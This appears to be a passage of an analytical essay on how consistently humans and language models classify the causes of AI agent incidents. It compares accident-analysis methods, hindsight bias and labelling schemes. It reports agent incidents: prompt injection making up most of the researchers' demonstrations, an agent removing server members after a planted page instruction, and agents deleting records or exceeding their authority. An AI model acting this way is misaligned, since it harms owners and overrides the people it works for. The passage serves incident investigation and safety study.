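*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a review by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, concluded that most of 14 papers reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force's safety centre, raised a similar objection to it, arguing that in three of the papers the good overall figure came from rejecting codes that clearly did not apply. Shappell replied that the detailed codes were the Defense Department's additions, not part of HFACS itself, and that the sensible response was to have fewer of them. Ergai's results support him to some extent,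 since agreement fell as the categories became finer. But the Air Force had already stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because it found the codes unreliable.

Analysts who use system-wide methods also differ. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the Sewol ferry accident in South Korea. The two that used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%. Hulme and colleagues tested 30 expert analysts and also found that analysts agreed more with each other when using STAMP-CAST than when using AcciMap, although the correlations for every method were weak to moderate. A more structured method may help two analysts agree, though it did not make individual analysts more consistent with themselves.

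### How well AI labellers agree

For their catalogue of agent incidents, Wang and colleagues had two language models from different companies use a written guide to answer the same six questions about each incident. Kappa ranged from 0.65, for whether a decision by the agent caused the harm, to 0.88, for who the attacker was, if there was one. The two models' answers differed on at least one question for 134 incidents, slightly more than half, and a third model settled the disagreements. High agreement on each question can still produce this rate, since two labellers who agreed 88% of the time on each of six independent questions would differ on at least one question for just over half of the incidents.

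The arbiter, GPT-5.6-luna, then labelled the 72 incidents with real-world harm again without seeing the existing labels.

| Question | Matching labels | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an attacker? | 66 of 72 (92%) | 0.68 | About 74% |
| What was the root cause? | 55 of 72 (76%) | 0.70 | About 21% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Raw agreement is much higher for attackers, but the kappas are almost the same because most of these incidents had no attacker, so labellers could often agree by guessing "none".

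The same model had helped settle the original labels, so this check was not fully independent. One of the researchers also read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final attacker and root-cause labels in all 30, but accepting an existing label is easier than choosing one. The labellers worked from summaries and followed the rule of choosing the cause closest to the agent's decision. Their agreement therefore shows that models can apply the guide fairly consistently, but not that the guide selects the most useful cause.

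Both the HFACS participants and the AI labellers agreed least about decisions. In Ergai's study, kappa was 0.46 for "decision error" but 0.82 for "physical environment". If agent incidents follow this pattern, reviewers should agree more on prompt injection, which leaves text in a log, than on poor self-knowledge. But in *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a study of errors associated with surgical deaths, reviewers reached 0.85 for decision-making errors, up from 0.80 before the researchers refined their tool. Clearer definitions may also help reviewers agree about agent incidents.

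### Knowing how it ended

An incident reviewer normally knows the outcome, which can change how they judge what came before it. In an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, recounted in GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four of the groups each read a different ending, and the fifth read none. All five then estimated the probability they would have given to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one.

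Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports that people judged an outcome more likely once they believed it had happened, even if it hadn't. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. Fischhoff called the tendency to see a reported outcome as inevitable "creeping determinism".

The change in relevance matters most for choosing a cause, because it can make an unremarkable access setting look like an obvious warning. However, the evidence for Fischhoff's original result is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, including one from 2025.

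Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision's quality by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and learned how they had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first study with 692 participants instead of the original 20 and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

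Suppose two companies switch off the same approval step for the same reason. One company's agent then deletes an old test folder, and the other's deletes client records. The two decisions were equally careless, but reviewers will probably be harsher on the second company and quicker to call its decision the primary cause.

If all the reviewers know the same bad ending, hindsight may push them towards the same answer and raise their kappa without making the answer any better. They are more likely to disagree when they know different endings, as when one team reviews a near miss and another reviews the disaster that followed. An organisation could check for hindsight by giving a second reviewer the log only up to the harmful step and asking which facts look dangerous.

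### Finding what the method looks for

Reviewers can also differ because they follow different instructions. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions. Those causes then typically become the problems the organisation fixes. Because the study examined manuals, the low overlap between methods in the ferry analyses is more direct evidence that the choice of method affects the findings.

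The guide that Wang and colleagues wrote for their labellers has the same limitation. Its eleven root causes include an untrusted instruction, a wrong target and the fabrication of facts, but not poor self-knowledge. Ash started background scripts with no stopping point, and a labeller using this guide would put that error under another heading, if it fitted any. A search of the catalogue for poor self-knowledge would find no cases, even if it had contributed to many.

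Reviewers can agree on a cause because their categories are too broad to show how the failures differ. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two accidents involving the same model of self-driving car. One car failed to deal with unexpected braking, and the other misidentified a stop sign. Two reviewers could easily agree to record both as collisions caused by unfamiliar conditions, but an engineer would need to know what went wrong in each.

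### What one label does to the statistics

Wang and colleagues' catalogue has 199 eligible incidents. The most common root cause by far is "untrusted instruction", which is behind prompt injection and accounts for 82 incidents (41%). But the catalogue combines different kinds of evidence, and prompt injection is common in only some of them.

| Kind of evidence | Incidents | Prompt injection | With an attacker |
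|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in real use | 72 | 2 | 10 |
| Researchers' demonstrations on released products | 89 | 76 | 88 |
| Companies' evaluations and threat reports | 38 | 4 | 11 |
| All | 199 | 82 | 109 |

Among the incidents that caused harm in real use, the most common root causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21). A company that saw only the bottom row might spend most of its safety budget on filters for planted instructions and leave its live database within the agent's reach. The bottom row differs partly because security researchers look for attacks and report the ones that work, but have less reason to demonstrate that an agent can confuse two folders.

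The first row alone is also not a good reason to stop defending against prompt injection. Researchers' demonstrations give companies a chance to fix a weakness before criminals use it, so a low count of real attacks may partly reflect successful defence. Some attacks may go unnoticed. Of the 76 demonstrated injections, 44 disclosed data, and an owner is less likely to notice a copied file than a missing database. The counts also give a small loss the same weight as a large one.

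The one-label rule can also undercount unchecked authority, because the labelling guide allows that label only when no other cause applies. If an agent deletes the wrong database and nobody had to confirm the deletion, the incident counts only as "wrong target". The 21 recorded cases are therefore a minimum. A company that wants to know how many incidents a confirmation step might have prevented would also have to examine the other 51.

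Labelling errors affect some conclusions more than others. In the blind relabelling, the model's labels differed from the catalogue's on whether there was an attacker in six of the 72 incidents. Even if the catalogue had missed an attacker in all six, 56 incidents would still have had none, so the conclusion that most had no attacker is safe. But the relabelling gave a different root cause for 17 incidents, and the two leading causes are only two incidents apart, so another reviewer could easily reverse their order.

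### One label, several, or both

The main alternatives are to record every cause, or to give the event one label and its causes several.

| Scheme | Possible entry for the constitution incident | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | Untrusted instruction | The categories add up to the number of incidents | The other causes disappear |
| Several causes | Prompt injection, authority confusion and possibly poor self-knowledge | Readers can count how often each cause occurs | More thorough reviewers record more causes |
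| One event, several causes | Event: removal of members without approval. Causes: as above | Readers can count events once and still see the causes | Reviewers may still disagree about the causes |

*Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean accident reports, uses the second scheme. Its coders gave each cause category a 1 if the report explicitly identified it as a cause or contributing element, and a 0 if not. A 0 can therefore mean that investigators ruled out the cause or that nobody looked for it. A form for agent incidents should let reviewers mark each cause as present, ruled out or unknown. Otherwise an organisation that keeps poor logs will appear to have incidents with few causes.

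The third scheme is more common in healthcare research. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, researchers gave each incident a primary type and coded its contributing factors separately. Two researchers independently classified 40 investigations, reaching a kappa of 0.95 on the primary type and 0.82 on the more detailed question of what went wrong. These figures measure agreement about the events, not their causes, because only one researcher coded the contributing factors in each report, with weekly meetings to settle unclear cases.

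This is still the best of the three schemes for most incident databases. Reviewers give the event a single label, which they seem to agree on well, and don't have to discard causes they may disagree about. A company that needs only a quick count could reasonably keep one label, as long as it publishes its tie-break rule.

### Records that tell the causes apart

Reviewers also disagree because the record contains too little information. Ezell and colleagues' framework divides possible causes into three domains and links them to the evidence needed to test them.

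| Domain | What it covers | Example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | A security scanner misses a malicious instruction in a tool | System documentation, change logs, and logs from each software component |
| Context | The task, the tools and the information available | A limit on requests stops a support agent from seeing a customer's orders, so it gives generic advice | User requests, outside text, and each tool's version, state and errors |
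| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and builds a duplicate | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions |

An incident can be labeled with more than one domain, and EchoLeak involved all three. "Cognitive" here refers to flaws in the agent's observable behavior and does not assume a human-like mind.

Reviewers who rely on news stories often have to guess, because the stories seldom contain these records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the exact model and system version, basic information about the tools, and logs with sensitive details removed. Developers should keep the complete logs and make them available to investigators on request.

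The records a reviewer needs to choose between causes may not last long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep no data. If an owner discovers an incident after two months, the records may be gone.

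The next table applies the same approach to the three mechanisms. It excludes the agent's later explanation of its own behavior, which is a poor substitute for records made at the time.

| Mechanism | Record to obtain | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Everything the model received before the harmful step, with the source of each part | Outside text directs the action, and the agent then follows it | The complete input contains no such text, or the agent had already acted when the text arrived |
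| Poor self-knowledge | The agent's reasoning and messages before the act, and a copy of its actual tools, permissions, files and running programs | The agent relies on a claim about itself that the copy contradicts | The agent describes the relevant facts correctly and acts anyway |
| Authority confusion | Verified account identities, and the orders and permissions in force at the time | The agent obeys somebody with no right to give the order, or exceeds a rightful one | The owner gave a valid order beforehand that covers the action |

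Confirming that a mechanism was present doesn't prove that the harm depended on it. Proving that may require a replay. The second row is the hardest to complete because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. If the reasoning never mentions a false belief, the reviewer should therefore record "unknown" rather than "ruled out".

For the constitution incident, a reviewer could compare the edit history of Negev's page with the times when Ash read it and removed each member. If Negev added a name only after Ash had removed that person, the ban table did not cause that removal. Ash's reasoning from the same moments might show whether it had noticed the edits. To judge authority confusion, the reviewer would need the date when Chris, the owner, told Ash that the server was Ash's. Even with that date, two reviewers who agreed on the facts could still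 disagree about how much he had authorised.
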